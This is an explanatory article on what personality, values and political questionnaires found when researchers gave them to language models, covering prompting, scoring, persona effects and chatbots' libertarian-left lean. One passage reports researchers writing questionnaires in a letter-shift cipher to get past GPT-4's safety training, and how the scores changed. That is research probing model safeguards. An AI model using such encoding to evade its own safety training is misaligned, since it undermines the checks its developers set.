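# What psychological and moral questionnaires found when administered to language models

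## How is a questionnaire given to a language model, and which ones were used?

A psychological questionnaire is a fixed list of questions or statements with set answer options and a rule for turning the answers into a score. Psychologists, pollsters and moral philosophers wrote these questionnaires for people. Starting in 2022, researchers also gave them to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scored the replies much as they would a person's. Researchers call the questionnaire an instrument and each question or statement in it an item.

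One item in the Political Compass Test, a popular online political quiz, states that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave this item to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and told it to pick one. GPT-3.5 agreed when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement but disagreed when asked for its "view". That change of word should not matter, yet it reversed the answer, so any reported result has to be read along with how the researchers put the item to the model.

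### Why researchers began in 2022 and 2023

Much of the work started as a check for bias, because companies were already using language models to screen job applications and moderate social media, and the models had learned from text full of human prejudice. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, argued that established inventories could reveal such biases more systematically than improvised test questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used opinion polls for similar reasons. Experts choose the topics and wording, the multiple-choice format fits easily into a prompt, and researchers can compare the model's answers with those people gave to the same questions.

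Other researchers wanted to describe a model's character, or at least the regularities in its output that resemble one. *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations* recounts that Miotto and colleagues gave a 60-item personality inventory to OpenAI's davinci model in 2022. *Large language model psychometrics*, a 2025 review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues, uses words such as "personality" only for systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about an inner life.

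Other researchers hoped that models could stand in for survey respondents. Argyle and colleagues (2023) described a survey participant to a model and asked it to predict how that person had voted in the 2016 US presidential election. An instruction to answer as a particular kind of person is called a persona prompt. Researchers can check such a prediction against the person's actual vote, whereas an audit of the model itself has no correct answer to check against.

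### The instruments

Big Five inventories measure how a person typically behaves, on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The 44-item Big Five Inventory contains statements such as "I see myself as someone who is outgoing, sociable". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), a format called a Likert scale. HEXACO inventories, which come in 60-item and 100-item versions, measure six traits. One of these, honesty-humility, has no direct counterpart in the Big Five. Psychologists built both kinds of inventory to compare people with one another, so a score means little without other people's scores for comparison.

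The Political Compass Test places a respondent on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Its 62 statements cover six topics: country and world (7), the economy (14), personal social values (18), wider society (12), religion (5) and sex (6). A weighted sum of the answers gives the two coordinates. Each statement has four response options, none of them neutral, so a person without a view must still agree or disagree. Critics say the test is biased and lacks a theoretical basis. Röttger and colleagues counted twelve articles that had used it on language models by February 2024.

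Shalom Schwartz's surveys measure what people find important in life, rather than how they usually act. His theory distinguishes ten basic values, including benevolence, security and power; a refined version has nineteen. Each item in the 57-item revised Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire has versions with male and female pronouns. Pellert and colleagues gave both to the same models and treated any difference between the scores as a sign of gender bias.

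Pollsters use the World Values Survey to describe societies, giving it repeatedly to representative samples in many countries. Two of its best-known dimensions run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. When researchers give its questions to a model, they usually ask which country's answers the model's answers resemble most.

Moral-dilemma sets are the most varied family. The Defining Issues Test uses dilemmas to assess how developed a person's moral reasoning is, following the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral stages. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Researchers often group the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with these, although it contains no dilemmas and measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Computer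 scientists also wrote collections specifically for models, such as ETHICS, which has more than 130,000 scenarios. These collections are large, but they lack the decades of human results available for psychologists' tests.

### Base models and assistants

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

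Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers the raters prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant so that the second model scores its answers highly.

A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow a questionnaire item with an answer or with another item. An assistant treats the item as a request and may decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues tested both kinds among nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, including OpenAI's davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with human feedback. Pellert and colleagues used older, smaller models of the BERT type, which do not hold conversations, so no single procedure works for all of these models.

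### Four ways of getting an answer

*QSTN* (2025), which describes a software package for giving questionnaires to models, groups the current methods into three types: reading token probabilities, restricting the output to the listed options, and classifying an open-ended answer afterwards. Models that cannot hold a conversation need another method, zero-shot classification.

**Sampling a number or letter.** The researcher writes the item, the options and an instruction such as "Only answer with the label" into a prompt, and records the reply. Without such an instruction, many assistants do not choose an option. Röttger and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to ten models in January 2024 and counted a reply as valid only if the model picked one option. Three of the four GPT models tested gave no valid replies. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose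 on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed in 95% that it could not express an opinion and set out arguments for both sides in 63%.

Most researchers therefore used forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of the listed options; ten of the twelve articles in the review by Röttger and colleagues did so. When the researchers tested a plea that they would otherwise lose their job, the Llama 2 models, which had followed simpler instructions, stopped complying. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers under any of the prompts. Forced choice replaces answers such as "I have no view" with a choice of side. When a model answers only some of the items, its score is based on those alone. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPsychoBench*, still report high rejection rates when researchers reuse human scales directly. They address this with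 a short role-playing prompt, but the persona it introduces may itself affect the answers.

Researchers can read a model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the answer options, without having it write a reply. Santurkar and colleagues presented each poll question with lettered options and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as the next token. For example, the letters A to D might receive 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, while E, "refused", receives 0.10 and tokens that are not options receive the remaining 0.40. The method discards the 0.40, sets the refusal aside and rescales the other four probabilities to add up to one, which gives the model an "opinion" of 60% A, 30% B, 8% C and 2% D. The refusal rate is 0.10 divided by 0.60, the total for all five options, or about 17%.

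This method gives a full distribution over the options from a single query, but it discards the probability on other tokens, which may include the start of the model's actual reply. An assistant that would begin with "My answer is" puts little probability on any letter, and the letter it favours at the first token may not match what it would go on to write. Some models also favour an option such as A because of its label or position. Researchers who rely on a company's interface may receive only the most probable tokens (the top 20 from OpenAI's), so an option can be missing.

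Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, measured how much such choices matter by comparing eight methods on ten newer open-weight models, with 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. As one check, they reversed the order of the options or replaced their full text with letters, then measured how well a model's answers agreed across the versions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, agreement reached 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the output was restricted to one valid option. The models were playing assigned voters, so these figures may not apply to a model that answers without a persona, but they are still a strong reason to distrust findings based on first-token probabilities alone.

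In **stance classification**, the researcher asks an open question, lets the model answer freely, and has a person or a second program label the answer as agreeing or disagreeing. This method is the closest to ordinary use, since few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Only two of the twelve Political Compass articles used it, and both had classifiers with only two labels, "agree" and "disagree", so a reply that weighed both sides had to be given one or the other. Two labels also don't record the strength of agreement, which the test requires because it distinguishes "agree" from "strongly agree". Ahnert and colleagues had the same model write the text and then choose the matching option, which allows finer labels but reintroduces a forced choice at the second step. Their method did well on their robustness check, scoring 0.76 for the largest models, but it required much more computation.

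In **zero-shot classification**, a classifier takes two sentences and estimates how likely the second is to follow from the first. Researchers use a questionnaire item as the first sentence and each answer option in turn as the second, and they treat a higher score as stronger endorsement of that option. "Zero-shot" means that the classifier was not trained on the questionnaire. Pellert and colleagues preferred this method because it avoids the random variation in generated text and because they could run and publish the exact models.

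Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-Trained Language Models*, adapted the item "Has it happened that people whom you counted on disappointed you?" from a scale of how coherent people find their lives. They turned it into the pair "People whom I counted on disappointed me" and "It often happened to me", and varied the adverb from "never" to "always". The raw score was 0.94 for "often" but 0.41 for "always". Much of that gap reflects how common the words are in ordinary language, so they normalised the scores across the adverbs and across related verbs. The eight adverbs then scored between 0.1239 and 0.1272, where equal scores would be 0.125 each, so any finding from this item depends on differences in the third decimal place. The models also needed extra training on sentence pairs before they could do the task. In the main results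 this training changed the models' own weights, so the questionnaire measured modified models.

### From answers to a score

Once there is an answer to every item, a Likert inventory is simple to score: average the items that belong to a trait. The one complication is reverse-keying. Some items describe the opposite of the trait, so agreement with them must lower the score. On a scale from 1 to 5 the score of a reverse-keyed item is 6 minus the answer; on a six-point scale it is 7 minus the answer. Take four statements on extraversion in the style of the Big Five Inventory, with invented answers:

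| I see myself as someone who... | Keying | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is outgoing, sociable | normal | 4 | 4 |
| is full of energy | normal | 4 | 4 |
| tends to be quiet | reversed | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| is reserved | reversed | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

The scores add up to 15, so the extraversion score is 15 divided by 4, or 3.75. A researcher who forgot the reversal would report 3.25. If the model refused the last item and the researcher left it out, the score would rise to 4.0.

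Reverse-keying guards against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. A respondent who answers 4 to everything scores 4, 4, 2 and 2, which averages 3.0. Any other constant answer also averages 3.0, because the normal and reversed items cancel out, so a habit of agreeing doesn't look like extraversion. But a score of 3.0 can then come either from a model whose answers describe a moderately outgoing person or from one that returns the same digit for every item. Only the answers to individual items can distinguish the two, so it helps when researchers publish them. Reverse-keying doesn't protect against social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, because such a respondent will agree with flattering statements and disagree with unflattering ones.

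### Temperature and repeated runs

A model that samples its answers can give a different one each time, and the temperature setting controls how much they vary. Suppose that, for one item, a model gives probability 0.6 to the answer 4, 0.3 to the answer 5 and 0.1 to the answer 3. At temperature 1 it will return these answers in about those proportions. At temperature 0.5 the most likely answer becomes more common, and the proportions are roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At temperature 0 the model always returns 4. The run is then repeatable, at least in principle, but the results don't show that 5 also had a substantial probability.

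A single run at a temperature above zero is one draw from this distribution. Röttger and colleagues found that eight of the twelve Political Compass articles did not report their generation settings, and that six of those eight had very likely run each prompt only once, at a default temperature above zero. Averaging repeated runs reduces the sampling error. In the example above, the answers at temperature 1 have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the standard error of the average is 0.06 after a hundred runs and 0.006 after ten thousand.

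This precision applies to one model under one prompt. People differ because they have had different lives, and someone who calls herself outgoing on one item will probably do so on the next. This correlation between items across people lets psychologists speak of a trait. A hundred runs of one model all draw on the same probabilities, and their spread depends on a temperature that the researcher chose. If each item goes into a separate prompt, a run that returns 5 on the first item is no more likely than any other to return 5 on the second. If the whole inventory goes into one conversation, the answers correlate because the model predicts each one from text that includes the earlier ones. Researchers who count the runs as a hundred respondents in a significance test will therefore find "significant" differences that a small change of wording could remove.

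Some researchers create variation on purpose. Serapio-García and colleagues placed a different persona description before the items each time, so that one model produced many simulated respondents, and then computed the usual statistics across them. Ye and colleagues call this treating the model as a population, rather than as an individual whose answers should stay the same when the wording or the order of options changes. A model can do well on the first approach and badly on the second, because high consistency across personas shows that it plays assigned characters coherently but doesn't show how stable its answers are without an assigned persona.

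## What personality did the models report?

GPT-3's answers to a personality inventory described someone close to the human average. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave OpenAI's davinci model the 60-item HEXACO inventory, which has ten items for each of six traits. They sent each item in a separate prompt and asked for an answer on a five-point scale. They tested eleven temperatures from 0.0 to 1.0 and collected 100 responses per item at each, except at 0.0, where the answer doesn't vary. They discarded 1.73% of the responses, mainly because the model had written a sentence instead of a number.

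The table compares GPT-3's average scores across all temperatures with those of a sample of college students and a sample of adults from the general community.

| Trait | GPT-3 | Student men | Student women | Community men | Community women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 3.75 | 3.04 | 3.30 | 3.76 | 3.98 |
| Emotionality | 3.05 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.87 | 3.37 |
| Extraversion | 3.51 | 3.47 | 3.49 | 3.26 | 3.32 |
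| Agreeableness | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.10 | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.54 | 3.31 | 3.58 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Openness | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.54 | 3.62 | 3.59 |

Five of GPT-3's six scores fall within the range of the four human averages, and the sixth, extraversion, is only 0.02 above it. Miotto and colleagues noted that GPT-3 scored relatively high on honesty-humility, as women do, and low on emotionality, as men do.

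The researchers also asked the model for its age and gender. The ages averaged 27.5 years and ranged from 13 to 75. About 67% of the gender answers were female and 32% male. Both results depended on the sampling temperature. The model gave its age as 33 at temperature 0.0, and its answers averaged 25.6 at 1.0. The share of female answers fell from 85% at 0.1 to 60% at 1.0. The average of 27.5 therefore depends partly on which temperatures the researchers included. They asked the two questions independently, so the answers can't be combined into a profile of one young woman.

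The trait scores changed much less. Agreeableness changed most, rising from 3.10 at temperature 0.0 to 3.28 at 1.0. The paper's discussion states that extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness fall as temperature increases, but its results show all four rising slightly.

GPT-3's answers did not consistently reproduce the correlations between traits found in people. Honesty-humility and extraversion had a correlation of −0.09, close to the −0.11 and −0.09 in the two human samples. But honesty-humility and agreeableness, which correlate at about 0.25 in people, had a correlation of 0.01 in GPT-3's answers. For honesty-humility and conscientiousness, the correlation was −0.13, against 0.18 and 0.13 in people. These mismatches are unsurprising, since each item went to the model in a separate prompt. The only significant positive correlations were among extraversion, agreeableness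 and conscientiousness. All three scores rose with temperature, and the researchers pooled answers from different temperatures, so temperature may have produced these correlations.

### Scoring the text that models write

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, had the model continue a text that opened with each of 50 Big Five statements, instead of asking it for numerical ratings. They went through the questionnaire 30 times. A zero-shot classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation showed, for example, extraversion or introversion. They converted these probabilities to a scale from 1 to 5 and reported the median for each trait. They scored emotional stability instead of its opposite, neuroticism.

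GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored close to the midpoint on every trait, from 2.97 for openness to 3.41 for agreeableness. Two other models of that period, XLNet and Transformer-XL, scored between 3.01 and 4.02. GPT-3 scored 4.19 for agreeableness but 2.79 for emotional stability, the lowest of the six models tested. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had the highest agreeableness (4.41) and extraversion (4.06), and scored 3.79 for emotional stability.

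GPT-2's scores near 3 may reflect a tendency to elaborate on whatever text it receives. When the researchers gave it the statement "I don't talk a lot", one continuation began "I'm more of an introvert". The questionnaire also contains statements that point the other way, such as "I start conversations". A model that elaborates on each statement will produce introverted text for some items and extraverted text for others, so its score will end up in the middle.

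Karra and colleagues also compared GPT-2's output with a sample of web text similar to its training data. They measured the difference in trait scores with the Wasserstein distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distances were small, between 0.03 and 0.10, for text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt. When they used the questionnaire statements as prompts, the distance for extraversion rose from 0.05 to 0.63. They considered the prompted text a better guide to the model's traits because random web text is mostly factual. It is equally plausible that the questionnaire changed the character of the text it was meant to measure.

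### The Machine Personality Inventory

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, built a Big Five test for models called the Machine Personality Inventory. They took items from public-domain inventories written for people and put them in the second person, such as "You love to help others". The model picks one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The main version has 120 items, and the researchers compared the models' answers with those of 619,150 people who took a human inventory of the same length.

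They argued that an average score does not by itself show a personality, because a respondent with a stable trait should also answer different items about that trait similarly. They measured this internal consistency by the standard deviation of the item scores within each trait, after reverse-scoring the items that need it. A lower standard deviation means more consistent answers, and the average for people is about 1.0.

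The standard deviation is needed to interpret the scores of BART, an older model not trained to follow instructions. Its openness score had a mean of 3.00 and a standard deviation of 2.00, which is possible on a five-point scale only if half the items score 1 and the other half score 5. Its results on the other four traits also fit a mixture of 1s and 5s. A model that chose the same extreme option for every item would produce this pattern, because some items are reverse-scored. BART's extraversion score of 4.00 therefore probably reflects only how many items were reverse-scored, rather than an outgoing personality.

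GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) also scored 4.00 for extraversion. Its other averages were 3.50 for openness, 3.83 for conscientiousness, 3.58 for agreeableness and 3.12 for neuroticism, all within about 0.3 of the human averages. But it often gave conflicting answers to items about the same trait, with standard deviations from 1.22 to 1.76, compared with 0.99 to 1.06 for humans. These figures don't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the model had reached human-level consistency. The claim holds better for Alpaca 7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, whose standard deviations were between 0.87 and 1.08.

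Another instruction-trained model in the study, T0++, scored 4.39 for agreeableness, 4.33 for conscientiousness and 1.57 for neuroticism. Researchers later often reported this agreeable, conscientious and calm profile for chatbots.

### The chatbots of 2023

In *Who is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combined thirteen questionnaires into a benchmark called PsychoBench. They tested three OpenAI models and two Llama 2 chat models from Meta. The prompt described each model as a helpful assistant that could reply only with numbers. The researchers shuffled the items and ran every questionnaire ten times, at or very near temperature 0.

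Three of the questionnaires measure personality: the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the Eysenck questionnaire and the Dirty Dozen. The Eysenck questionnaire adds up yes-or-no answers to score neuroticism from 0 to 24. Its lie scale, from 0 to 21, is meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably. The Dirty Dozen uses a scale from 1 to 9 to measure three socially undesirable traits, including Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude to others) and psychopathy.

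| Scale | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Extraversion | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agreeableness | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Neuroticism (Big Five) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Neuroticism (Eysenck) | 6.5 | 13.1 | 16.4 | 21.8 | 3.9 | 10.5 men, 12.5 women |
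| Lie scale | 13.7 | 14.0 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 7.1 men, 6.9 women |
| Machiavellianism | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Psychopathy | 4.1 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

On the Big Five Inventory, every model scored above the human average on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and below it on neuroticism. The differences in openness and extraversion were mostly modest, but some models differed greatly from the average on the other three traits. GPT-4 scored about 1.7 human standard deviations above the average on conscientiousness and agreeableness, and about two below it on neuroticism. Llama 2 7B was only slightly more agreeable than the human sample. That sample consisted of 1,221 young people in China with an average age of 20, and another comparison group would give different gaps. For instance, respondents in the study by Jiang and colleagues had an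 average neuroticism of 2.80, compared with 3.3 in this sample, although that study used a different inventory.

GPT-4's results on the other two questionnaires fit this profile, but the other models' results did not. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the human average for neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory, yet it scored 21.8 out of 24 on the Eysenck questionnaire, about twice the human figure. It also scored high on agreeableness, but both it and the two Llama 2 models scored higher than the American comparison students on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A tendency to answer yes could explain part of the Eysenck result, since GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored 19.7 out of 23 for extraversion there, but Huang and colleagues did not test for it.

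Scores for the same model differed widely between studies. Text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 for agreeableness and 3.12 for neuroticism on the Machine Personality Inventory, but 4.9 and 1.5 on the Big Five Inventory in PsychoBench. Both teams set the temperature to 0, but they used different items and prompts, and only the PsychoBench prompt described a helpful assistant. The first scores make the model look like an average person, while the second make it look exceptionally kind and calm.

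The models' flattering scores may reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. All five models scored above the human averages on the lie scale, and GPT-4 scored highest. The scale covers common failings, with items such as whether all of one's habits are good and desirable. Psychologists treat a high score in a person as a sign of this bias, because hardly anyone is free of such failings. The score is weaker evidence of bias in a chatbot, which has no daily life in which to show these failings. But a model that chooses the flattering answers to these items may also do so on items about kindness and worry.

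Huang and colleagues also tried to get past GPT-4's safety training by writing the questionnaires in a simple cipher, with each letter shifted by three places. Agreeableness fell from 4.8 to 3.9 and conscientiousness from 4.7 to 3.9, while psychopathy rose from 1.2 to 4.7. They described the answers as closer to human answers and presented the method as a way to reach the model's "true thoughts". But the scores mostly moved towards the middle of each scale, and errors in reading the cipher would have the same effect.

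### Repeating the test

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of GPT-3*, gave text-davinci-003 a set of questionnaires on 9 December 2022 and again on 14 December, with identical settings. Both times the model answered that it was 25 years old and white. It gave its gender as female the first time and male the second. It also answered yes when asked whether it had friends, had a home and ever slept.

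The researchers compared the answers to each item on two dates, five days apart, using the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.50 is poor. On a 60-item Big Five inventory, agreement was 0.99 for agreeableness and 0.94 for conscientiousness, but only 0.54 for negative emotionality (neuroticism). On the 100-item HEXACO, it was 0.95 for emotionality and 0.00 for honesty-humility, and conscientiousness, which had been stable on the Big Five inventory, scored only 0.38. The model took each test once per date at a temperature of 0.7, so the differences may come from random sampling rather than from any change between the dates.

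The first version of the paper reported a prosocial profile for text-davinci-003, with below-average Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The revised version interprets a score only if the agreement between test dates was at least fair and reliably above zero, and neither scale met that standard for text-davinci-003. Across all the models in the revised version, most of the scores that met it were within one standard deviation of the human average, though text-davinci-003's altruism score was above that range.

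In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), GPT-3.5 took a full battery of tests several times. Its scores changed between dates, and the paper argues that a human-like personality should not vary much, because psychologists define personality as a pattern that lasts across time and situations. The paper compares the scores only by eye and calculates no reliability coefficients, so it is hard to judge how unstable they were. Some other systems were difficult to get answers from. GPT-4, for example, declined a self-esteem questionnaire even when told to pretend, replying that it had to be transparent about its nature.

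Results from later in 2023 suggest the opposite. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) reports testing GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Big Five Inventory every two weeks from mid-September. The model's average trait scores did not change significantly, even though OpenAI moved from one version to another during that time. Both findings can be true, because an average can stay the same while individual answers vary, and a test that finds no significant difference does not prove that two scores are equal. There is good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo's average was repeatable under one procedure, but much weaker evidence for the stability of a single run, which is what many early studies reported.

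At a reviewer's request, Bodroža and colleagues repeated their tests on six newer models on 24 and 29 June 2024. They counted how many of 21 scales showed at least fair agreement between the two dates that was reliably above zero. The count was 17 for Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only 6 for GPT-4 and 5 for Google's Gemini. On seven scales, GPT-4's two sets of answers agreed less than chance would predict. GPT-4o scored above the human average for conscientiousness on both inventories and below it for Machiavellianism.

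Companies have since replaced these models, and scores do not carry over from one version to the next, as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed. Newer models may also refuse to answer. Xie and colleagues dealt with this in 2026 by assigning the model a role.

### What persona prompts change

Such a role can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of giving text-davinci-003 a personality. The first was a single sentence, such as "You are an open person". For the second, they replaced the trait in such a sentence with descriptive keywords, had the model write a short portrait of a person with those qualities, and placed the portrait before every item. The table gives the score on the trait that each prompt was meant to raise.

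| Trait | No persona | One sentence | Written portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 |

A single sentence raised the model's conscientiousness score by more than a point. Neuroticism was harder to raise. Calling the model neurotic lowered its neuroticism score slightly, and the written portrait raised it by only 0.63. Jiang and colleagues' portraits also changed traits they did not target, and some of these changes made the reported personality more desirable overall. The portrait for agreeableness raised conscientiousness to 4.75 and reduced neuroticism to 1.71, while the one for extraversion raised conscientiousness to 4.54.

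Text-davinci-003 also answered more consistently when it was assigned a character. With the openness portrait, the standard deviation of the openness items fell from 1.76 to 0.76, below the human average. With the agreeableness portrait, the standard deviation of the agreeableness items fell to 0.00, because every item received the maximum score.

Jiang and colleagues also had the model write short essays about imagined situations, to test whether the effect extended beyond multiple-choice items. Human readers judged whether each essay showed more or less of a trait than one written without a persona. Their judgements matched the intended direction 68% to 90% of the time for the portraits meant to raise a trait, but only 45% of the time for the portrait meant to lower conscientiousness, which is no better than guessing.

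Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four roles: an ordinary person, a hero, a psychopath and a liar. As an ordinary person, it scored close to the human averages. As a psychopath or a liar, it scored higher on the undesirable traits and was more introverted. It also scored lower on the lie scale, since admitting bad habits fits a bad character.

Further training gives less control over a model's personality scores than a prompt does. Karra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts from people who scored above 4 on a given trait. Texts from agreeable people slightly lowered its agreeableness, from 3.41 to 3.33. Texts from open people raised its openness from 2.97 to 3.47, but its extraversion rose even more, from 3.07 to 3.63.

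These results make it misleading to speak of "the" personality of a model. A model can produce many profiles, and a questionnaire records the one that the prompt brings out. This is true even when researchers add no persona, because the standard prompts often contain one already. PsychoBench's default prompt described a helpful assistant, and in their 2024 tests Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human.

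The default profile still matters in practice, since it may be the one most users meet. But it applies to a particular version of a model under a particular prompt. GPT-4's agreeableness score of 4.8, for example, came from the 2023 model in the role of a helpful assistant, and the cipher alone lowered it by almost a point.

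## Did political tests place chatbots on the libertarian left?

Most political tests researchers gave chatbots in 2023 placed them on the libertarian left. On the Political Compass Test, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, this means a score below zero on both. "Libertarian" here means permissive views on social questions, since the economic axis covers free markets separately. Teams using different models and tests found the same political leaning, but the distance from the centre changed a lot with the wording of the prompt.

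### ChatGPT and two voting guides

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) reported three experiments on it in *The political ideology of conversational AI*. They pre-registered all three, filing their plans in advance. Two used voting advice applications, websites that ask people about current issues before an election and show which party agrees with them most. The third used the Political Compass Test.

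The German application, the Wahl-O-Mat, had 38 statements for the 2021 federal election, and each party supplied its official answers. ChatGPT agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with 5 and was neutral on 13. A party gets one point for an answer identical to ChatGPT's and half a point if only one of the two is neutral. The Greens got 27.5 points out of 38, or 72.4%.

The researchers then ran the test five more times. They repeated the same prompts, reversed the order of the statements, added "please" and "thank you", negated each statement, and translated the prompts into Spanish. The table shows ChatGPT's percentage agreement with each party.

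| Party | Main run | Same prompts again | Reversed order | Polite wording | Negated | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 67.1 | 63.2 | 71.1 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Social Democrats | 64.5 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 65.8 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| Greens | 72.4 | 65.8 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 75.0 | 71.1 |
| Liberals | 55.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 47.4 | 51.3 |
| Conservatives | 55.3 | 56.6 | 51.3 | 48.7 | 47.4 | 56.6 |
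| Nationalists | 38.2 | 44.7 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 39.5 |

The Greens came first or tied for first every time, and the Nationalists always came last, but the gap between them varied widely. It was 34 points in the main run, 21 when the researchers repeated exactly the same prompts, and 47 with polite wording. One run with polite wording isn't enough to tell whether politeness made the difference, because the gap had already changed by 13 points between runs with identical prompts.

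ChatGPT's answers supported higher taxes on air traffic and tighter limits on rent increases, as the Greens' did, but were the opposite of the Greens' on four other statements. ChatGPT rejected a general motorway speed limit and supported abolishing the "solidarity surcharge", an income tax supplement. It also agreed that only victims of political persecution should receive asylum, and that companies should decide whether employees may work from home.

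The Dutch application, the StemWijzer, had 30 statements. The green party GroenLinks again came first, with 47% agreement, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats with 40% each. These figures are lower than the German ones because they count only identical answers, and ChatGPT was neutral on 11 statements. Under the German rule, its agreement with GroenLinks would be 63%.

Some of the Dutch answers were not libertarian. ChatGPT opposed letting coffee shops legally buy and sell soft drugs, and it opposed assisted suicide for people who consider their lives complete. It was neutral on the controlled sale of cannabis in the German test, but on the Political Compass Test it agreed that "possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a criminal offence". A person could hold all three positions on drugs, since they concern different policies, but a model's label depends on which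 of these policies a test includes.

On the Political Compass Test, ChatGPT landed in the left-libertarian quadrant with the original prompts and all five variants. Hartmann and colleagues said their evidence covered 630 political statements, but that number counts every repetition and variant. The three tests contain 130 different statements.

### How agreement became a vote share

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with German voters, and this comparison makes the bias look larger than it was. They needed to turn agreement scores into something like votes, so they divided each party's agreement by the total for all six parties:

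p(party) = agreement with the party ÷ sum of agreement with all six parties

The six scores in the main run add up to 352.8, so the Socialists' score of 67.1 gives them a 19.0% share. Their actual share of the vote was about 5.3%, after the researchers rescaled the results so that the six parties added up to 100%. The difference is the 13.7 percentage points that the paper reports as ChatGPT's strongest deviation from the electorate.

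Most of that difference comes from the formula. If a respondent agreed equally with every party, and so had no political lean, the formula would give each party one sixth of the vote, or 16.7%, however small the party was. The last column of the table shows the result for such a respondent.

| Party | ChatGPT's share | Actual share | Reported excess | Excess with equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
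| Socialists | 19.0% | 5.3% | +13.7 | +11.4 |
| Greens | 20.5% | 16.2% | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| Liberals | 15.7% | 12.6% | +3.1 | +4.1 |

A respondent with no lean would appear to favour the Socialists by about 11 points, which leaves only 2.3 points for ChatGPT's preference. For the Liberals, the formula gets the direction wrong. ChatGPT agreed with them less than with the average party, yet the paper reports an excess of 3.1 points and treats it as evidence of a libertarian lean. Only the excess for the Greens mostly reflects ChatGPT's preference.

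The formula has this effect because agreement scores are much closer together than votes. Even parties that oppose each other share some positions, and every neutral answer earns half a point with any party that takes a clear position, whereas a voter chooses only one party. Applied to the Greens' own official answers, the formula would give a 28% chance of voting Green. The agreement scores are better evidence of ChatGPT's lean than the vote shares.

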